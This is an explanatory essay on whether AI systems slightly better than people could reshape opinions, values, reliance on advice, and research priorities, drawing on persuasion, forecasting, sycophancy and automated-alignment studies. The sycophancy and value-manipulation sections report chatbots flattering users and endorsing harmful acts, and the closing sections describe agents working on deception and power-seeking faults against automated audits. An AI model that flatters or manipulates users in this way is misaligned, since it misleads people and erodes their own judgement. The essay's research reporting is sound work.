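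False claims don't seem to be more persuasive than true ones. When researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How do AI models persuade?*, suggests that models trying to provide a lot of information may run out of reliable facts. People can't be relied on to notice the inaccuracies. In experiments with expert persuaders, people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

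### How much would this change real opinions?

Much of the effect on opinions fades. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked their participants the policy questions again, and 2,782 responded, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. The researchers found no lasting effect on donations from either AI or canvassers. A chatbot that people talk to every day might have a more durable effect, but these experiments did not test that. They also measured opinions on particular policies, which can change without lastingly changing people's values.

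Both studies paid volunteers to take part, and few people want to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot outside a survey. If a campaign got 5% of voters to do so, and each responded like the people in the follow-up, average opinion among all voters would move by about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points several months later. A persuader with ten times the audience will usually shift average opinion more than one who is twice as convincing. AI can hold many more conversations than a team of canvassers, but its reach is still limited by how much time voters are willing to spend listening.

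Some opinions are also harder to change than others. The positions in these experiments were on subjects such as housing and transport, where many people have no firm view. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That could matter in a close election, but most people would still choose the same candidate. Friends and doctors may also be more persuasive than an AI because people already trust them, whereas all the human persuaders in the expert experiments were strangers.

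Opponents can use AI too. Suppose a voter talks to a persuader from each side and the two effects add up. If one side uses AI and the other uses a championship debater, the AI's side gains about 6 points. If both use the same AI, neither gains anything. A small lead would therefore matter most while only one side has it. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that both sides using the same AI would give power to the companies that build the models, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

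### Why follow a slightly better adviser?

AI can also influence people by advising them. Someone who wants to make good decisions has a reason to listen to an adviser who is right more often than they are, even if the adviser isn't trying to change their mind.

Suppose a manager gets 75 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions right and an AI system gets 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 35 decisions. The AI will be right on 20 of those, and the manager on 15. If the manager can't tell which cases are which, the best policy is to follow the AI on all 35, even though this replaces a right decision with a wrong one in 15 cases. The AI then settles every disagreement, although it gets only 5 more decisions in 100 right than the manager does.

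The manager could do better by overruling the AI when its advice is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, calls this "appropriate reliance". It requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and follow only the correct advice. Always following a more accurate system can improve someone's results without meeting this standard.

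People seem to find it difficult to tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI gave correct advice 75% of the time and researchers varied how the advice was presented. The presentation affected how often people agreed with the AI but not how well they distinguished its correct advice from its mistakes.

Another risk is that many people who follow the same AI system will be wrong about the same things at the same time. A hundred managers working alone would make different mistakes, and some might notice each other's.

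### Are AI systems better forecasters than people?

Forecasting is a good test of advice because anyone can compare the predictions with what happened. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting tournaments, projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. It then compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the best AI forecasters on 99 questions from its spring tournament. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the AI team scored −1.25, within the margin of error of zero, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals did better than every individual AI forecaster in the spring, so the near-tie depended on combining several systems.

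*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Several AI systems had scores on ForecastBench, the institute's test for this comparison, that were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes this result. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The human predictions date from 2024, and the institute had to compare them statistically with answers to newer questions. The institute itself lists the age of these predictions as a limitation and planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone, although they do better in teams.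 Good Judgment also cites Metaculus as saying that its professionals lead by a large margin, but this was no longer true in the spring tournament.

Another objection is that a tie on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, is weak evidence about who would forecast better without seeing the market's price. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price, which they can copy. Dominus (2026), writing on a forecasting forum, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the price they were given. The superforecasters' median forecast didn't beat it either.

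In September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) notes that the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world and that the questions covered only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, also describes recent tournaments as more like exhibition matches than strict tests. AI forecasters are probably about as good as the best people on short-term questions, but they have not been shown to beat the best human teams.

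Decision-makers often need forecasts of what will happen if they choose one policy over another, and these are harder to make. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts still thought the systems were behind top superforecasters. If Henrich and Gil-White's account of prestige applies to AI, people may trust their conditional forecasts anyway because the same systems win tournaments on ordinary questions.

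AI forecasters can also gain influence without being better than people. According to Hindustan Times, a prediction from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, an organisation can get forecasts for decisions that would never have justified hiring a human team. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that traders already use such systems and that one of the companies, Mantic, has worked for the British government.

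### Do people follow AI advice?

People don't always follow the better adviser. When they get advice from other people, they typically move only about a third of the way towards it, even when going halfway would make them more accurate. Some experiments have found that people trust computers too little, and others that they trust them too much. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on a system after hearing or seeing that it was more accurate. A well-publicised small lead in accuracy could therefore make people follow a system more often, though most of these experiments used simple advice rather than long conversations.

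People may be less willing to rely on AI for questions of taste or morality, where they can't easily check who is right. But *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that AI advice can affect moral judgments even when the advice is inconsistent. It also cites research suggesting that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of excessive trust, from five experiments. The AI's advice was usually wrong, but people with access to it almost never said they didn't know. Without a reward for accuracy, they became much more confident and much less accurate. When the researchers rewarded correct answers, people asked for the advice less often, overruled it more and answered more accurately. Traders with their own money at risk may therefore be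 more careful with AI advice than someone asking a chatbot a casual question. Even with the reward, people admitted ignorance far less often than those without access to the AI.

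## Could they change what people value?

The persuasion experiments measured opinions rather than values. Values are the things, such as honesty, loyalty or wild places, that people care about across many situations. They shape people's opinions on questions they haven't yet considered, so a change in values could matter more than a change in any one opinion, and it would be harder to detect.

### Opinions, values and value drift

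*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic and two research groups, describes a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system could mislead her about the facts, for instance by describing a forest full of endangered species as degraded scrubland. If someone corrects the mistake, she will probably return to her old view. But the system could also pressure her, without her noticing, into thinking that economic needs should come before nature. Correcting her facts would then not change her view, and she would apply the same priorities to similar decisions later.

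The two cases look identical in a survey about this one project. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask people about other forests, and ask again much later.

Values can also change for the better. Most adults, for example, would not want back all the values they held at fifteen. Value drift is a change in what people care about that they did not choose and might not approve of on reflection, whereas moral learning is a change they would still endorse after understanding how it happened.

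*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) gives a fairly clear case of people changing in response to arguments. The study assigned 1,332 university students to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. The share of campus meal purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. The students knew they were in a philosophy class and could argue back. If a canteen app had produced the same fall by flattering people who ordered vegetables, many of them would object if they found out.

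The reflection test can fail because the person reflecting has already changed. Someone slowly talked into valuing obedience may approve of that change. A partial remedy is to ask whether the same arguments in a different order would have led the person to the opposite value. If so, the person has less reason to trust the conclusion.

### Are human values reliable in new situations?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, argues that human values may share a weakness with machine-learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike their training data. An attacker can search for inputs that make these systems fail, as the researchers who beat KataGo did. People formed their values in a narrow range of circumstances, and Dai suspects that those values may give more or less random answers outside that range.

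An AI system could expose this weakness while sincerely trying to help. It could give people new powers faster than they can work out how to use them, or offer them pleasures much harder to resist than social media. A user who asks for moral arguments could get some that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

Dai also worries about deliberate manipulation. A manipulator can easily check whether the target has adopted the desired value, so developers can train a system to get better at manipulating people. Training a system to protect people is harder, because someone must first define the difference between manipulation and useful information. People who are unsure of their values are also more vulnerable than dogmatists, because they have to keep listening if they hope to learn, whereas a dogmatist can have an AI system block every challenge.

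Critics reply that people can reason explicitly and often notice when a situation is beyond their understanding, and that this has worked tolerably well in a world very unlike the one humans evolved in. Dai agrees that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but points out that both sometimes err in the same direction, and gives cults and Nazism as examples of people exploiting this. One critic considers reasoning the danger and intuition the safeguard, because a grand theory can be used to justify mass killing that intuition would forbid.

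Another reply is that better arguments can improve people's values. Arguments helped turn people against slavery, and anyone who refused to hear powerful moral arguments would have missed those against slavery too. A system that can write misleading arguments can also write the best objections to them.

Much depends on whether sound moral arguments are more persuasive than unsound ones. In persuasion experiments, telling a model to make things up left it about as persuasive as before, which is not encouraging. Researchers can't repeat that test for moral arguments because they have no agreed list of right answers.

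Researchers can measure how good moral advice seems to people. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to compare advice from GPT-4o with advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, readers rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful, though these ratings don't show whose advice was right. It might take a weakly superhuman system to produce an argument that could mislead professional philosophers, but a less capable system could probably mislead everyone else.

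### Praise from a machine

Approval can change people without any argument. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, proposes that people have an innate drive to feel liked and admired, especially by those they like and admire. In *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, he says people treat some of their motives as foreign "urges", like a smoker's craving, and others as "desires" that belong to them. He thinks they tend to sort their motives in whatever way lets them feel most liked and admired.

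If Byrnes's theory is right, steady praise could change what a person regards as their own values. Suppose a man wants to cut off his brother after a quarrel but is also ashamed of wanting to. He may dismiss the wish as passing anger if his friends disapprove, but come to see it as a principle if a chatbot tells him every evening that he is setting healthy boundaries. This is an inference from the theory, which is itself a hypothesis.

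Chatbots do approve of people readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study published in *Science*, tested 11 leading models for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. They measured how often each model endorsed what a user had done or planned to do:

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, models endorsed the action 48% more than people did. The human rate was 39%.
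- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, models endorsed the action in 51% of cases. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the forum had ruled against the writer.
- On 6,560 statements describing possibly harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, models endorsed 47%.

In the study's headline result, models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. That figure matches the average gap across the three results, so it appears to be in percentage points. Only the first result compares models with people on an ordinary mix of questions, since the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design. The affirmation could be subtle. In a case that The Decoder describes, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human answer was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o blamed the park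 and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on 7-point scales after the sycophantic reply than after the critical one.

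| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% better, and in the live chat they were 13% more inclined to use the system again. Believing a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not protect them from its effect.

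The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. The researchers also measured people's intentions just after one exchange. Someone can decide that she owes no apology this time and still care about apologising when she is wrong, so these are changed judgements rather than changed values. If people's values had changed, they would habitually think themselves right across many disputes, and testing for that would take months.

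All of this happened with systems that nobody considers wiser than the best human advisers, and even a small lead over those advisers could strengthen the effect. On Byrnes's account, approval means more from someone we admire, so praise for an essay should mean more from a system known to write better than any novelist. Cheng and colleagues found limited support for this, as sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

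### Handing over moral judgements

To find out how often something similar happens outside experiments, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. A version of Claude rated each relevant conversation for three risks: that it could distort the user's picture of reality, replace the user's value judgements, or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations.

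Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would still be about 76,000 of every 100 million conversations a day. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

In the conversations with a moderate or severe risk to value judgements, users themselves nearly always asked Claude for a verdict, such as whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulative. Claude often answered with labels such as "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users rarely objected.

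The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already occurred. In 0.018% of conversations, users had acted against their values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then saying "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted value judgement. But their method relied on people expressing regret or resentment in the same conversation. Someone whose values have changed may feel neither, so the search was unlikely to find the most complete cases of value drift.

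The ratings are also fairly coarse. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a "mild" case rated "moderate" counts as agreement.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. They also made up a larger share of rated conversations in late 2025 than in late 2024. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed. Developers who train models on such ratings may unintentionally reward the behaviour that creates the risk.

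### How AI could select a culture

People also take their values from stories, jokes, teachers and games. In *Machine Culture* (2023), Brinkmann and colleagues argue that AI now affects all three stages by which culture evolves. As *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises it, AI systems create new ideas, chatbots pass ideas on, and recommender systems influence whom people learn from. People's preferences also shape the models, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the result as a feedback loop.

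A recommender can change a culture by filtering what people see, without persuading anyone. Suppose that half of popular stories praise ambition and half praise contentment, and that a recommender makes the stories that praise ambition 5% more likely to be copied in each round. Those stories would make up 73% of the total after 20 rounds and 92% after 50. Real audiences get bored and look for something different, which would slow this down. No single recommendation would look like an attempt to change anyone's values, and the recommender could have this effect without being good at anything else.

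Superhuman ability matters most in creating new ideas. In its match with Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move, Move 37, that it estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000. It had found the move by playing against itself. Go professionals later adopted other moves from Go programs, including an early corner invasion that teachers had long discouraged. Their sense of good play changed along with their technique, and most of them would probably call this learning.

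Such discoveries don't automatically last. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) used a computer simulation and an experiment in which people passed strategies on to one another. It found that machine-discovered strategies can persist in human groups, but only if people can learn and teach them and can see that they work. Discoveries by a weakly superhuman system may meet both conditions more easily than those by a far stronger one, since experts can follow more of what the weaker system does. The second condition is much harder to meet for values, because no test comparable to counting wins in Go can show whether a new ideal of friendship is an improvement.

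AI doesn't need superhuman ability to make people's work more alike. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, so each writer had a reason to take the help, but these stories resembled each other more than the unaided ones did.

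A model's training seems to affect whether people who use it write more alike. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) found that essays became more similar when people wrote with a model trained on human feedback, but did not find this with an earlier model that lacked such training.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) is more directly about values. In the experiment, 118 people in India and the United States wrote about their own cultures. The Indian participants wrote in a more Western style when they had AI suggestions. But people can adopt a style without adopting the values behind it, and none of these three experiments followed writers long enough to see whether their thinking changed too.

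### Learning from people who learned from models

Developers train new models partly on what people write and prefer, and earlier models have already influenced both. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this feedback loop could fix a population's beliefs in place, including false ones.

In one mathematical model, an AI system and *N* − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number. Each round, the people receive new evidence and tell the AI what they believe and how confident they are. The AI combines their answers and reports the result to them. People treat the AI's report as independent evidence, although their own earlier opinions went into it. They therefore count those opinions twice, become more confident, and pass the extra confidence back to the AI.

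Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. Each trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by:

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If this is below 1, the recycled confidence dies away and the group reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate. Chance errors from the early rounds then determine the group's answer, and everyone becomes more and more certain of it. With 100 people, this happens whenever both weights are above 0.1.

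That threshold looks alarmingly low because the AI adds up everyone's confidence. If it averaged people's beliefs instead, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1), and the expression would reduce to λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves. A weakly superhuman system would give them good reason to, as in the earlier example of the manager. But a system that really was ahead of people would also bring knowledge that did not come from its users, which Qiu and colleagues expect to work against lock-in.

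The model concerns a question with a true answer. Questions of value may not have one, so the closest equivalent is a loss of variety in values. Qiu and colleagues simulated this with 100 copies of a small language model, each with a view on a topic such as whether population decline is good. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority" that only summarised their own views. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. The simulation shows only that the process can happen, because the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority, and language models may be more easily swayed than people.

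They also looked for it in 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend also turned downward at each of the three model updates they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

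Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence. A drop in variety may mean only that people found new uses for an updated model, and the topics someone asks a chatbot about are a poor guide to what they value. A company with its own chatbot could run a better test by randomly giving some users a version that did not learn from recent conversations.

### What people prize once machines can do it

AI can affect the values of people who never talk to it, because they hear about what it can do. In *The AI Effect*, Santoro and Monin (2023) asked participants how essential various attributes are to being human, after having some of them read about advances in AI. Those who had read about the advances rated attributes that people think machines lack, such as morality, personality and relationships, as more essential than the other participants did.

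The ratings measure beliefs about human nature, and reading one article may not change those beliefs for long. But people tend to take pride in what they think makes them human, so a lasting change could affect which abilities parents encourage and which ones earn respect. That might be welcome if people came to care more about kindness than about mental arithmetic. News of AI progress was enough to produce the effect, even though AI had no general lead over people when Santoro and Monin ran their experiments. A widely reported win over the best humans would presumably make it stronger.

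This way of keeping something distinctively human works only while people believe that machines lack it. Morality was one of the attributes that gained importance, yet readers in a study by Dillion and colleagues already preferred a chatbot's moral advice to a well-known philosopher's.

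## Could they change what researchers work on?

Besides the value of the answer, a researcher choosing a question has to consider whether she can afford the work and whether it would help her career. She is also limited to ideas that someone has thought of. An AI system slightly better than people at research tasks could affect all three constraints.

### How a small lead could steer a field

Suppose a biologist could spend ten months on either of two questions, and she picks the second because she thinks its answer is worth 20% more. If an AI system then cuts the time needed for the first question to eight months, that question offers 25% more value per month than before, and she has a reason to switch. Other biologists who reason the same way will switch too, though nobody has changed their mind about which question matters more. A cheap assistant of ordinary ability could also have this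 effect, but a system that beats the best biologists can shorten more of the work.

These savings will probably vary by field. *AI in Science*, a 2026 paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, contrasts biology, which has plenty of data for AI to search, with physics, where researchers have few anomalies to work from.

An AI system can also propose and rank research projects. If its suggestions are slightly better on average than a professor's, a student has reason to follow them, just as the manager in the earlier example had reason to follow a slightly more accurate adviser. A thousand students who consult the same system may then end up with nearly the same list of projects.

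Career incentives can strengthen both effects. Hiring committees and funders look at papers and citations, so if AI helps scientists publish more and get cited more, ambitious young scientists will choose questions that AI can help with. The Matthew effect, in which scientists who already have recognition tend to receive more of it, may then enlarge their early advantage.

### A study of 41 million papers

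The largest study of these effects is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise, from titles and abstracts, which papers had used AI. It found 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts.

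To measure breadth, they used a second language model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They randomly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from a discipline, found the centre of each batch, and measured the distance from it to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times for each discipline.

| Measure | With AI, compared with without |
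|---|---|
| Papers per scientist each year | about 3 times as many |
| Citations per scientist each year | about 4.8 times as many |
| Average time before leading a project | 7.3 years, against 8.7 |
| Breadth of topics | 4.6% smaller |
| Citations between papers that build on the same work | 22% fewer |

The AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in all six disciplines, and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields. Hao and colleagues also found that how much scientists used AI on a topic depended on the amount of available data, and hardly at all on the topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding priority. That fits the biologist's case, in which people move to the questions that AI makes easier to answer.

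### Cause or selection?

Successful scientists may simply be more likely to take up AI. When Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, AI users still published more and received more citations. That makes it less likely that selection explains the whole difference, but scientists with similar early records can still differ in ambition, money or colleagues. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused the difference.

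Some of the gaps could also come from how the study counts people. The career analysis counted anyone who had published a paper using AI as an AI user. Scientists who publish more have more chances to qualify, so AI users would look more productive even if AI had no effect on their output. If AI papers were scattered at random, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20% chance of having at least one, against 2% for a scientist with three.

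The career analysis also left out scientists who were still publishing after 2022. Someone who started in 2014 could therefore be counted as a new project leader only if they became one within about eight years, whereas someone who started in 1985 had decades. Since AI use has grown, AI users probably started later on average, which could partly explain why they seemed to become project leaders faster.

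I would be even more careful with the 4.6% figure.

The AI papers share methods and vocabulary, which may place them closer together whatever their subjects. Papers that use electron microscopes might cluster in the same way. Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied, but they compared AI papers with other papers, which doesn't show what range of topics science would have covered without AI. AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, so they narrow science as a whole only if they replace broader work.

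Most of the AI in the study was also well below top human level at research. The most common methods were older pattern-finding tools, such as support vector machines and image-recognition networks. Results for the years since 2023 point the same way but are preliminary. The study therefore provides a fair amount of evidence about costs and careers but very little about systems that propose ideas.

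Other evidence suggests that AI can widen research. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after AlphaFold made predicted protein structures widely available, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins that had one. AlphaFold had made the neglected proteins easier to study, so biologists moved towards them. Early-stage drug development has not made the same shift so far.

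*Does artificial intelligance advance science?* (2026) reports that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited, though much depends on how researchers use it. AI could make individual papers more novel and still narrow a field. When people wrote short stories with ideas from GPT-4, the stories were more creative but also more similar to each other.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go provides a long record of what experts do after a machine overtakes them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the Go program KataGo to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. If KataGo gives its own preferred move a 52% chance of winning and the player's move 49%, the player loses three points and scores 97 out of 100.

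The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other strong programs followed in 2017. After 2016, players also tended to play earlier in the game the first move that made its sequence different from every previous game in the researchers' database.

Before the programs arrived, new moves scored about 0.61 points lower than familiar moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Both kinds of move then improved, familiar ones by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which narrowed the difference to about 0.09 points.

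Shin and colleagues checked whether players had just memorised what the programs did. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well, even though by then nearly every game has reached a position no one has seen before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line. Memorisation probably explains some of the improvement, but not all of it.

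The scores come from a program much like the ones players train with, so they could favour players who have picked up its style. The study also can't show that novelty caused the better play. Go programs went from a small lead over the best humans to a very large one within about a year, so most of the improvement in human play happened while players were learning from strongly superhuman systems.

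Professional Go players have made more novel moves since the programs arrived, but their openings have become less diverse. Both can happen because many players may adopt the same new move within a month.

### Why science is harder to correct

AI changed how Go players try to win, but not the aim of the game. A player who copies a bad idea from a program will lose games and can drop the idea within weeks. Scientists also have to decide which questions are worth answering, and they may not learn for decades whether they chose well.

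*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI, distinguishes "crisp" research tasks from "fuzzy" ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. On fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, reasonable experts may disagree. Experts can also agree and be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give up the idea. Physicists corrected this mistake because they could test the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think such correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

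The scores that scientists do receive are noisy. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A young researcher who follows poor advice from an AI system could therefore easily be rewarded for it.

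### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI safety research contains both kinds of task, and AI companies have begun to automate parts of it. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The score runs from 0, if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, to 1, if it reaches its full potential. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days, and the Claude copies reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but it gave no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems.

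Each copy had started from a different vague suggestion. Without those suggestions, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still did nearly three times as well as the humans.

A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August 2026. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing the results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

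A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. For example, a model that rises from 40 to 85 out of 100 has closed 75% of its gap. On all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents had roughly 150 scored attempts per fault, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest, and the result doesn't establish that the agents are weakly superhuman researchers. Price may matter more than any lead in skill, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human cost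 $150.

The agents' ideas were very similar. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published work. On power seeking, 95% used one family of methods. The range of ideas the agents tried had no clear relationship with their scores. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge considered novel, the results on the target tests were as good or better. In a separate simulated audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

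The researchers also compared 30 runs that started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the human ideas made no difference. If that holds more widely, laboratories will have less reason to ask people where to begin.

### The same model without a score

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing time for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

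They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering almost entirely on their own, running hundreds of experiments and fixing faults. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but they abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Automated reviewers kept finding serious problems, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. David Africa, one of the authors, said an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

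A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways. Still, two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They have released their materials so that others can judge, and plan to test newer models.

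Chen and colleagues gave people eight hours, while the NeurIPS authors had worked for months, so the human comparisons in the two studies are very different. Even so, Opus 4.8 was impressive when it could check its score after every attempt and poor when it had to judge for itself whether an idea was worth pursuing.

### Who would set the priorities?

This unevenness could shift safety research towards problems that are easy to score. Anthropic chose its first problem because success had a single objective measure, and Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had public tests. They point out that automated researchers have no score to improve when a fault is too new or rare to have a test. At the prices in their study, $15,000 buys 100 hours of a human researcher or 3,750 hours of an agent, excluding the cost of computing. A laboratory that spends its money where it gets the most results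 will have a strong incentive to use agents.

It may also become too confident. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. But the gap was measured with the same automated audit whose scores Sonnet 5 had been working to improve, and the audit covered only the ten chosen faults.

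Bowkis and colleagues add that results are generally easier to measure in capabilities research, which aims to make AI more capable, than in alignment research. AI that is best at measurable work could therefore speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, even if everyone involved wanted the opposite.

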